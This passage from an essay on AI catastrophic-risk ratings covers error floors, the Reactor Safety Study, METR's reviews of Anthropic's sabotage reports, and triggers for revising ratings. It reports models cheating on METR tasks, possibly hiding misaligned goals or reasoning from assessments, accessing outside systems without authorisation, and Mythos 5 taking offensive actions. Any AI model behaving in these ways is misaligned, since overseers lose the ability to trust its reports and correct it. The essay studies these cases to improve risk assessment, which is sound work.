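| 10% | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 20% | Low | Medium | High |

To claim "very low" risk, a developer must therefore either be very sure of its argument or have good reason to think the models would be fairly safe even if the argument were wrong. The second may be easier to show while models cannot cause a catastrophe, as Anthropic argued for Claim 4.

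The calculation also shows which improvements are worth making. If the risk is 10% when the argument is flawed, halving the argued risk from 0.0023 to 0.00115 lowers the total only from 0.0121 to 0.0110. Halving the chance of a flaw instead lowers the total to 0.0072, which is "low". More safeguards against the known pathways would do little to improve this developer's rating, unless they also worked against dangers the developer had not foreseen.

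A longer period needs a separate calculation, because a flawed argument stays flawed from year to year. If the yearly risks stay the same, the chance of a catastrophe over ten years is about 2% if the argument is sound and 65% if it is flawed, for a weighted total of 8.6%. Treating 0.0121 as an independent risk each year would overstate the total at 11.4%. Bishop and colleagues similarly warn against using their one-use limit to calculate the chance of surviving many uses.

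### What past assessments suggest

The closest thing AI risk reports have to a track record is that of other attempts to calculate the risk of rare disasters in complicated systems. The best-documented attempt is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (American Nuclear Society) describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major accident at a nuclear power plant. Rasmussen planned to calculate the probabilities of countless chains of component failures and add them up, which no one had done for a reactor before.

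The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up an independent group in 1977 to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and the study a substantial advance. But they could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and believed its error bounds were in general "greatly understated".

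They found several causes. The study often had too little data, and some of its statistical methods were wrong. It had not managed to quantify common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several components at once, much as the failure of Claim 1 would undermine several parts of Anthropic's argument. The reviewers also weren't convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study concluded. Other errors overstated the risk. Rasmussen's team left out operators' ability to improvise during an accident, and it often chose the cautious values that regulators prefer.

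The industry thought the study was too pessimistic. *Science Applications, Inc.'s Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study's average estimate was too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400 (1981)*, a comparison with operating experience, cites an industry report with a milder view, that the error bounds were "perhaps understated" but not necessarily by much.

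The people who examined the study most closely agreed that its estimates were, or at least might have been, too precise, but they disagreed about whether reactors were more or less dangerous than it had calculated. For AI reports, this suggests that any first attempt at such a calculation has a substantial chance of being flawed, but not how high the risk would be if it were.

NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, according to Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 *Challenger* accident. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. Feynman noted that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

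NASA eventually flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, and less than one in a million under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The actual loss rate, 1 in 68, was about 1,500 times the managers' estimate, so both inputs to the floor were large in this case.

These cases don't give a reliable failure rate, because people remember the famous failures and nobody has counted the assessments that turned out to be right. They are more useful for showing what to check. For example, the Shuttle's managers estimated a much lower risk than the engineers who worked on it, so an AI developer could check whether its own technical staff would give a higher risk rating than the one it publishes.

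### Surprises and expert judgement

AI developers are starting to build their own record of revised risk ratings. thezvi notes that a later part of Anthropic's August report reclassified a risk from February as "low" instead of "very low", and takes this as a sign that there may be other errors. One revision among a handful of ratings is too little data to estimate an error rate, but it makes a 1% chance of a flaw in the argument look optimistic.

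Surprises since the last report are more informative if the assessor asks how likely they were in each case. Suppose the chance of a serious flaw was 5% beforehand. Then the developer finds that its models broke into outside systems months ago without anyone noticing. The assessor thinks there was a 10% chance of such a discovery if the argument was sound and a 40% chance if it was flawed. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flaw is now

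0.05 × 0.4 ÷ (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.17

Assuming a 10% annual risk if the argument is flawed, the floor rises from 0.5% to 1.7% a year, or from "low" to "medium". Any incident that would be unlikely if the argument were correct can raise the floor, even if it isn't catastrophic and doesn't lie on one of the eight pathways. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar test, in which analysts also predict smaller, more common accidents and compare the predictions with what happens. Developers would have a much better basis for this update if they predicted how many minor incidents they would find before the next report.

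Expert judgement has to supply the rest. Bishop and colleagues warn that experts are very poor at estimating the extreme tails of probability distributions. This is a reason to ask experts about the argument rather than directly whether the yearly risk is 0.01% or 0.001%. Both inputs are likely to be moderate numbers, such as 10%, which experts can relate to other arguments they have seen succeed or fail.

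For the risk if flawed, experts could start with the estimate they would have given before reading the safety case, since a worthless argument leaves them roughly there. They should go higher if the most plausible flaw would also have disabled the safeguards. Ord and colleagues admit that few people would claim to have much idea of this number for the Large Hadron Collider, and they work backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the worst case kills all 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk if flawed has to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the risk if flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody should assume so low a figure without a substantive argument.

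An AI developer can do the same. To defend a rating of "very low" when there is a 5% chance that its safety case is flawed, it has to argue that the yearly risk would be under 2% even if the safety case were badly wrong. Readers may find this argument easier to judge than a bare estimate.

### Why this doubt belongs inside the estimate

A developer might prefer to publish 0.23% and add that it has only moderate confidence in the figure, since climate scientists and intelligence analysts also state confidence separately from probability. This works when the doubts leave the average unchanged. For example, if the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.36%, the average is still 0.23%, and the developer can describe the spread in a note.

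Doubt about an argument usually changes the average. Suppose a flawed argument is equally likely to have made the estimate ten times too high or ten times too low. The true risk is then either 0.023% or 2.3%, and the average is about 1.2%, five times the original estimate. The average rises because correcting an overestimate can remove at most 0.23 percentage points, while correcting an underestimate can add far more. The doubt therefore raises the probability of a catastrophe even though the assessor doesn't know the direction of the error. With a 10% chance of such a flaw, the total risk is 0.32%, close to the milder result in the worked example.

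Nearly every alternative to an extremely low risk estimate is higher, so extra uncertainty is more likely to raise such an estimate than to lower it. This answers an objection that Ord and colleagues consider, that extra uncertainty could just as easily lower the risk. They agree that it could for an estimate in the middle of the scale.

If the developer leaves the doubt in a separate note, anyone who uses the rating to make a decision has to do this sum, and most won't. The Reactor Safety Study had a similar problem. Lewis and colleagues found that its executive summary, by far the most widely read part, didn't sufficiently emphasise the uncertainties and had "lent itself to misuse". A separate note is still useful for telling readers how far better evidence might change the estimate, as long as the rating already includes the doubt's effect on the average.

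### Raising the rating by one level

A simpler method is to publish a rating one level higher than the claims support. Anthropic did something like this in August when it moved from "very low" to "low". If each level represents ten times the risk of the one below, moving up one level is roughly the same as multiplying the estimated risk by ten.

The rule has a precedent in Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor that regulators licensed in the 1990s. The original safety case required the software in the reactor's main protection system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recount that industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A wider review then found that the plant would be safe enough even if the software failed as often as once in 1,000 demands, partly because the plant had a simpler backup system without software.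 The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and extensive testing later supported it.

At one stage, the experts seemed to reason that 1 in 1,000 was so cautious that they could treat it as the true figure. Bishop and colleagues object that nobody had said how confident they were in either number or what happened to the remaining doubt. Under their limit, the step is valid only with 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. But the people at Sizewell did check that the plant could tolerate the weaker figure. An AI developer that raises its rating from "very low" to "low" should also check that "low" is acceptable for its planned use of the model.

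The one-level rule is most defensible when assessors know very little about the inputs. Suppose Anthropic's claims supported a yearly risk of 0.05% and there was a 10% chance of a flaw. "Low" would then be the right rating for any risk if flawed from about 0.6% to 9.5% a year, so Anthropic could have reached the right answer without a precise estimate. (These figures are invented.)

Outside such cases, the rule can set the level too low or too high. If the argued risk is 0.01%, the chance of a flaw is 10% and the risk if flawed is 10%, the total is just over 1%, which is "medium", but the rule gives "low". If the argued risk is 0.23%, the chance of a flaw is 1% and the risk if flawed is 1%, the total is 0.24%, which is "low", but the rule gives "medium". The rule also raises the risk by one level however strong the argument is, so a developer gets no credit for a better one.

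The safety margin in the EU's code of practice adjusts the boundary rather than the estimate. On the illustrative scale, a developer might call its risk "very low" only if the argued estimate was under 0.03%, so that the estimate could be three times too low without making the rating wrong. This protects well against moderate errors in the inputs but poorly against an argument that is wrong altogether, because a bad enough argument can produce an estimate below any boundary.

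A developer can use the floor to work out how large the margin should be. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 0.4% risk if it is, the floor is 0.0004, which leaves 0.0006 of the 0.001 allowed for "very low". The argued risk then has to be under about 0.00067 (0.0006 ÷ 0.9). If the floor is 0.001 or more, no margin is wide enough for the risk to count as "very low".

### Objections to the floor

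The floor rests on two guesses, but leaving the term out is also a guess, either that the argument has no chance of being wrong or that the models would be perfectly safe if it were. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)*, which compares AI risk with the *Challenger* decision, describes probabilities in risk management as often imprecise and contested. Decision-makers still have to use them when doing nothing has consequences of its own.

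Ord and colleagues give a cleverer reply by applying the method to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and readers should take safety reports at face value. An estimate of one in a billion would still rise to about one in 10 million, because the 10% weight on one in a million contributes almost all of the total. This is convincing for particle accelerators but less so for AI. In the worked example, a 90% chance that 0.0023 is right and a 10% chance that 0.0121 is right gives 0.0033, which is "low". Someone who seriously doubts the method can therefore reject the move to "medium". At these levels of risk, the inputs can change the rating, so a developer has to defend them.

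The floor can also make every rating alike. If assessors always assume a 10% chance of a flaw and a 10% risk if flawed, no model can do better than "medium", and readers learn nothing about the model from its rating. The extreme form of this objection is that the method would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* treats the worry as irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny".

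Neither answer helps a reader compare two AI models, which requires assessors to set the inputs separately for each report. A second argument that doesn't share premises with the first reduces the chance that both are flawed. The Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis had three such layers: black holes should evaporate, any that didn't should be unable to lose their electric charge in the way the dangerous scenario needed, and any that were both stable and neutral would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues considered the combination much stronger than any one of the arguments alone. They also recommend having other people reproduce the work independently, and pitting a team that tries to demonstrate the risk against the team that wrote the assessment. Assessors can assign a lower chance of a flaw to a report that has passed these checks. If two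 reports still end up with the same floor, the similarity may be accurate, because what the developers don't understand about their models may well be a bigger danger than anything they have analysed.

Double counting is the most practical problem. The 0.0023 already allows for Claim 1 being false. An assessor who is asked for the chance that "the argument is wrong" may well think of Claim 1 first and include it again. Suppose that half of the 10% was really about Claim 1. Only 5% is left for unidentified flaws, and with a 10% risk if flawed the total is

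0.95 × 0.0023 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0072

This is "low", so the double counting alone would have made the rating "medium". The assessor should estimate how likely it is that the whole calculation, including its allowance for Claim 1, is seriously wrong. Similarly, if a developer has already reduced its confidence in a claim because of an incident, it should raise its estimate of the chance of an unidentified flaw only to the extent that the incident also casts doubt on the rest of the argument.

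Developers can reduce all three problems by publishing the argued rating and the adjusted rating side by side, with the inputs that separate them. In the worked example, the entry might be:

| | Yearly risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| If the argument is sound | 0.23% | Low |
| With a 10% chance of a flaw and a 1% risk if flawed | 0.31% | Low |
| With a 10% chance of a flaw and a 10% risk if flawed | 1.21% | Medium |

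Readers who reject the guesses can use the first line, and readers comparing models can see whether the argued risk has changed even if the floor hides the change. An assessor who thinks the risk if the argument is flawed is equally likely to be 1% or 10% can use the average, 5.5%, which gives a total of 0.76%. The single rating would be "low", but "low to medium" would better describe what the assessor knows.

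## Reviewing a rating and changing it

The developer chooses the boundaries, the confidence in each claim and the allowance for error, and it has an interest in a good rating. An outside reviewer can check those choices. METR reviewed three of Anthropic's assessments before it reviewed the August report. It agreed with all three ratings but doubted parts of each argument, and in one case it found Anthropic's evidence too weak to support the rating.

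### What METR saw and what it graded

METR had more information than the public when it wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave it an unredacted draft, a critique by Anthropic staff and sample data from the company's alignment tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had seen the model perform badly on purpose in tests. It wanted to check the answers in private interviews with employees, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

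One of these questions led to changes in the report. Anthropic had answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one lists 3 and 9. Readers who see only the final grades will therefore underestimate how much the review achieved. METR could not verify some other answers, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much its training had scaled up between models.

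The arrangement gave Anthropic a lot of control. It could check each review for confidential information before publication, and it could veto publication of the two 2026 reviews. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if one never appeared. METR wants to limit this control to redactions in future.

METR grades each major claim on three dimensions:

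- Adequacy of information: whether the developer presents its evidence clearly, without ambiguities that it could easily have resolved.
- Analytical rigour: whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the developer is realistic about how strong it is.
- Agreement: whether METR thinks there is strong evidence for the claim, in the report or anywhere else.

Because agreement can rest on outside evidence, METR can accept a rating and reject the argument for it.

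| Review | Anthropic's rating | METR's view of the rating | A claim that METR doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4: "very low" | Agree | Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks ("Mostly agree") |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6: "very low but not negligible" | Agree | Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the alignment assessment ("Uncertain") |
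| May 2026 | Risk from automated research by Opus 4.6: "very low" | Agree | Showing that the model can't fully automate research is enough to consider the risk low ("Uncertain") |

### Agreeing with the rating but not the argument

In October 2025, the argument came close to supporting the rating. METR accepted that each of the nine pathways in the pilot report contributed little risk. Its main concern was that a model might hide a misaligned goal almost by instinct, without writing out any reasoning that assessors could find. It considered this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's capabilities were so limited.

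The gap was wider by March. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Claim 2, that the alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6. They were uncertain about Claim 3, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. These grades are compatible because Claim 2 describes only what the assessors found.

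METR's two main objections were that the model might recognise artificial test scenarios and that the assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour METR knew about. When measuring how long a task the models could complete, for example, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and 5 in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had not checked both models in the same way. METR also thought Anthropic had too little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

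METR (2026) still agreed with the "very low but not negligible" rating, partly for a reason outside Anthropic's argument. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capabilities. After Anthropic revised its report in response to the first version of the review, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues but did not change its verdict.

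In May, METR relied on outside evidence even more. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the part of the February report on the danger that AI takes over research and development. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers at the company, so the risk of catastrophe from the model automating any kind of research was very low. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

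The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which all 16 employees would have chosen if they had thought the chance was 49%. On the illustrative scale, "very low" ends at a yearly risk of 0.1%. If there were a 49% chance that the model had this ability, the risk would be very low only if a model with the ability had less than about a 0.2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The survey didn't ask how likely such a model was to cause one.

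METR also thought the way Anthropic ran the survey could have made the model look less capable. Anthropic told employees that the survey was a main input to deciding whether the model had crossed a threshold, and it put the most important question in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Three people first answered that a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Its own trials with software developers had also made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

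Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the reasoning. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing that automation would become dangerous in AI research first. It also considered only full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

METR (2026) concluded that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on Anthropic's original report alone. It agreed because of later evidence from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any important field.

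METR also wrote an updated review, based on corrections it expected Anthropic to make. One of the five employees had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic was wrong to report that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. Anthropic had also left out the word "modest" when it described the software improvements. With both points corrected, METR had no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. But the corrections did not make the evidence stronger, and METR still found it inadequate.

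Later evidence that a rating was right doesn't show that the developer had good grounds for it at the time. Anthropic could not have known in February that months of public use would turn up nothing alarming, and it will have to rate its next model without knowing what public use will show.

A few weeks without known incidents is also reassuring only to the extent that people would have noticed one. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar (2026) points out that one of the incidents in the company's cybersecurity evaluations happened in April and went undetected for about three months. METR's "weeks" in March were therefore too short to rule out incidents of this kind. They were better evidence against large, visible harm, which is closer to what the rating was about.

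### What a reviewer agrees to

It is hard to know what METR agreed to in any of these reviews because Anthropic had not defined "very low". In its October 2025 review, METR described the risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. For example, Anthropic might estimate a yearly risk of 0.05% and take "very low" to mean under 0.1%, while METR estimates 0.5% and takes it to mean under 1%. METR would then record agreement even though its estimate was ten times as high.

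METR's severity grades have the same problem. METR calls an issue critical if the issue would make it significantly disagree with the key conclusion, and it found no critical issues in the three reviews. An objection that raises the estimated risk from 0.05% to 0.5% would change the rating if "very low" ends at 0.1%, but not if it ends at 1%, so METR can't grade that objection consistently without a boundary.

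A reviewer can avoid this by publishing its own estimate, as a range if necessary, and the boundaries it used. Ideally, it would write down the estimate before reading the developer's conclusion. METR similarly recommended that Anthropic's survey include an option such as "<1% chance" or let respondents enter any percentage. The advice also applies to METR's own verdicts of "Agree" and "Mostly agree".

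### The rating Anthropic corrected

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons "Very low but not negligible". In August it retroactively raised that rating to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic had discovered that a safeguard against help with biological weapons had not been running on conversations with contractors who give feedback on its models. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, a period that includes the February report. Anthropic wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

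thezvi mentions this correction, which is in section 4.6.1 of the August report, while he is discussing misalignment. He says it makes "very low" harder to defend. But section 4 covers chemical and biological weapons, and ai.rud.is identifies the corrected rating as the one for non-novel weapons. Anthropic did not retroactively change its February rating for misalignment. The correction bears on misalignment only indirectly, as a sign that other ratings may contain errors. Anthropic itself writes that the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

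Anthropic also looked for actual misuse. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the models. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

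That conclusion seems slightly at odds with the higher rating. One explanation is that the rating covers what could have happened, not just the actual events the search covered. Few people want to build such weapons, so a missing safeguard may be a serious weakness even if it does no harm for a year.

METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, so this was not a case of a reviewer approving a mistaken rating. A review of the written argument would probably have missed the problem, since Anthropic didn't know about it. But if a reviewer had asked Anthropic to confirm that the safeguard covered all of its traffic, somebody might have checked, as happened in 2025 with the question about training pressure.

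### Has the risk changed, or only what people know?

A rating can change because the risk has changed or because the assessors have learned something about a risk that was there all along. To separate the two, a developer has to estimate the earlier risk again using what it knows now:

change in rating = (earlier risk as estimated now − earlier risk as estimated then) + (present risk − earlier risk as estimated now)

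The first bracket is the change in knowledge and the second is the change in risk. The figures below are invented, but the pattern could easily occur when a developer finds and fixes a faulty safeguard.

| Estimate | Yearly risk | Rating on the illustrative scale |
|---|---|---|
| February's risk, as estimated in February | 0.05% | Very low |
| February's risk, as estimated in August | 0.30% | Low |
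| August's risk, as estimated in August | 0.20% | Low |

The published rating worsens from "very low" to "low", although the risk has fallen by a third since February. A reader who saw only the first and last rows would conclude that the models had become more dangerous.

Anthropic's correction makes this comparison possible, at least in words, for non-novel weapons but not for misalignment. Anthropic attributed the August change to increased uncertainty, which suggests a change in knowledge, but the models had also become more capable since February and the definition had changed. Without a new estimate for February, nobody outside the company can tell how much each factor contributed.

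The direction of past corrections can also show whether a developer's estimates are biased. If a developer expects its next investigation to raise its estimate on average, it should raise the estimate now. Increases can still be less common than decreases if they are larger. Suppose the estimate is 0.1%, and there is a 10% chance that an investigation will find a problem that raises it to 0.55%. There is then a 90% chance of finding nothing, which should lower the estimate to 0.05%, and the average is still 0.1%. An occasional large increase therefore doesn't prove bias if small decreases are common. But if several reports in a row contain increases and hardly any decreases, the developer's initial estimates have probably been too low.

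### What to score when catastrophes are too rare

Catastrophes are too rare for outcomes to show whether a rating was right. It would take about 330 years without one to favour a yearly risk of 0.1% over 1% by 20 to 1. A single catastrophe would be ten times as likely at 1% as at 0.1%, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use. Developers therefore have to test the parts of the argument that produce results more often.

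Near misses, which are events that could have led to serious harm if something else had also gone wrong, are one source of evidence for reviewing a rating. Suppose a developer predicts one serious incident before its next report and then finds four. If the prediction was right and the incidents were independent, the chance of finding at least four was about 2%, so the prediction was probably too low. Any estimate of catastrophic risk that the developer based on it is probably too low as well.

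Reviewers need to check whether incidents are independent, though. Anthropic's four cases of unauthorised access all happened in evaluations that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet, so they may be closer to one failure than to four. The number of incidents found also depends on how hard people looked. METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, because a claim to have found nothing concerning is more convincing from a company that keeps good records.

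Developers can also learn from a near miss by changing one circumstance and seeing whether the outcome gets worse. In one case, Mythos 5 had repeatedly said it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that it was not, and the model still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic judges that the models acted in a misaligned way but within a narrow scope, since they never stopped trying to solve the exercise. The experiment supports the judgment that the behavior was misaligned, because it weakens the excuse that the model thought it was in a simulation.

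Forecasts about individual claims are another source. One common way to score them is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a developer gives each of ten claims a 5% chance of turning out false by the next report, and two do. Its score is 0.18, while an assessor who had said 20% for each would have scored 0.16. The evidence from ten claims is limited, because two or more failures would happen about 9% of the time even if 5% was right. After several reports the record would be more useful.

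Anthropic missed a chance to test its staff's predictions when it surveyed them about Opus 4.6. The question had a three-month deadline, so the company could have compared the answers with what the model had done by then. But the "<50%" answer was too broad to show who had judged the model well. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about how its models would perform. In March, it complained that Anthropic had made few falsifiable claims about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete.

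Scores on such forecasts show whether events the developer calls "unlikely" happen about as often as it expects, which matters because the rating depends on those judgements. Good scores don't prove that the developer can estimate a risk of 0.1%. Some claims will never be scored. For example, if a model does have strong covert capabilities, the developer may not find out.

### Deciding in advance what would change the rating

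A trigger is an event that a developer names in advance and commits to respond to by changing the rating or reassessing part of the argument. Without triggers, the developer has to decide how much bad news matters when it already has a reason to play the news down. Claude's review of the August report, which The Next Web quotes, described the decision to raise the misalignment rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. People would still have disagreed if there had been a trigger, but they could have argued about it before they knew which answer was convenient.

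Several requests in METR's reviews amount to asking for triggers. In 2025, METR wanted Anthropic to identify which pieces of evidence would change its conclusion if they came out differently. In March, METR noted that Anthropic never specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would be incompatible with its view that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. Without such a limit, a developer can dismiss each new example as too minor to matter.

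Anthropic has something close to triggers. Its report on Opus 4.6 lists claims that must remain true for the assessment to apply to later models. METR wanted to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale with possibly weaker safeguards. This would work well because outsiders might notice if it stopped being true. A commitment in the February risk report was much vaguer. Anthropic wrote that it would need more comprehensive reports if it became less confident "for any reason" that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but it didn't specify how much less confident.

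The triggers in this table are invented, but they show the amount of detail that would be useful.

| If this happens | The developer will |
|---|---|
| Assessors find fewer than 12 of 20 planted problems | Recalculate the rating using the lower sensitivity |
| A safeguard turns out to have been inactive for more than a month | Re-rate every period that relied on it |
| A serious incident goes unnoticed for more than 30 days | Raise the chance of a flaw in the argument from 5% to 15% |
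| Another major developer starts using the model at scale | Reassess the risk of sabotage at other developers |
| Assessors find at least 19 of 20 planted problems in two reports running | Consider a lower rating |

If the risk is 10% a year when the argument is flawed, the unnoticed incident alone would move the rating from "low" to "medium". The table should also include a trigger for a lower rating. Otherwise ratings could only get worse, and developers would have a reason to avoid setting triggers.

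thezvi is doubtful that companies will honour such commitments. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, since nobody could afford strict rules that never loosened, but he thinks the bar should be much higher, especially when a model is about to trigger the rule. A developer could meet part of this concern by requiring an outside reviewer's consent before it waives a trigger, and by publishing the reason.

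A list of triggers also will not cover everything. The incidents that changed the August rating were outside the eight pathways, so a list based on those pathways would probably have omitted them. Developers should therefore be free to raise a rating when no trigger has fired, as Anthropic did. They should give special justification if they decide not to raise a rating after a trigger has fired.

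### Questions for reading a risk rating

1. What quantity does the rating measure? If the measure, the minimum size of catastrophe, the models or the period has changed since the last report, the two ratings are not directly comparable.
2. Where does the level begin and end? If the developer gives no numbers, a reader can ask whether the risk would be acceptable at 0.1% a year, and again at 1%, since either might be what the developer means.
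3. Which claim is weakest? This is the one to read most closely, above all if the harm would be large were it false. An outside reviewer's grades for individual claims are more useful here than its verdict on the rating.
4. Which premise do several claims share? The developer should estimate the total risk if that premise is false, as well as the chance that it is.
5. How much has the developer allowed for mistakes in its own reasoning? A reader should look for the rating before and after the allowance. If there is only one rating, it is worth asking whether the planned use of the models would still be acceptable one level higher.
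6. What would change the rating? The developer should name events that would raise it and events that would lower it, and say whether it has gone back to earlier ratings in light of what it has learned since.
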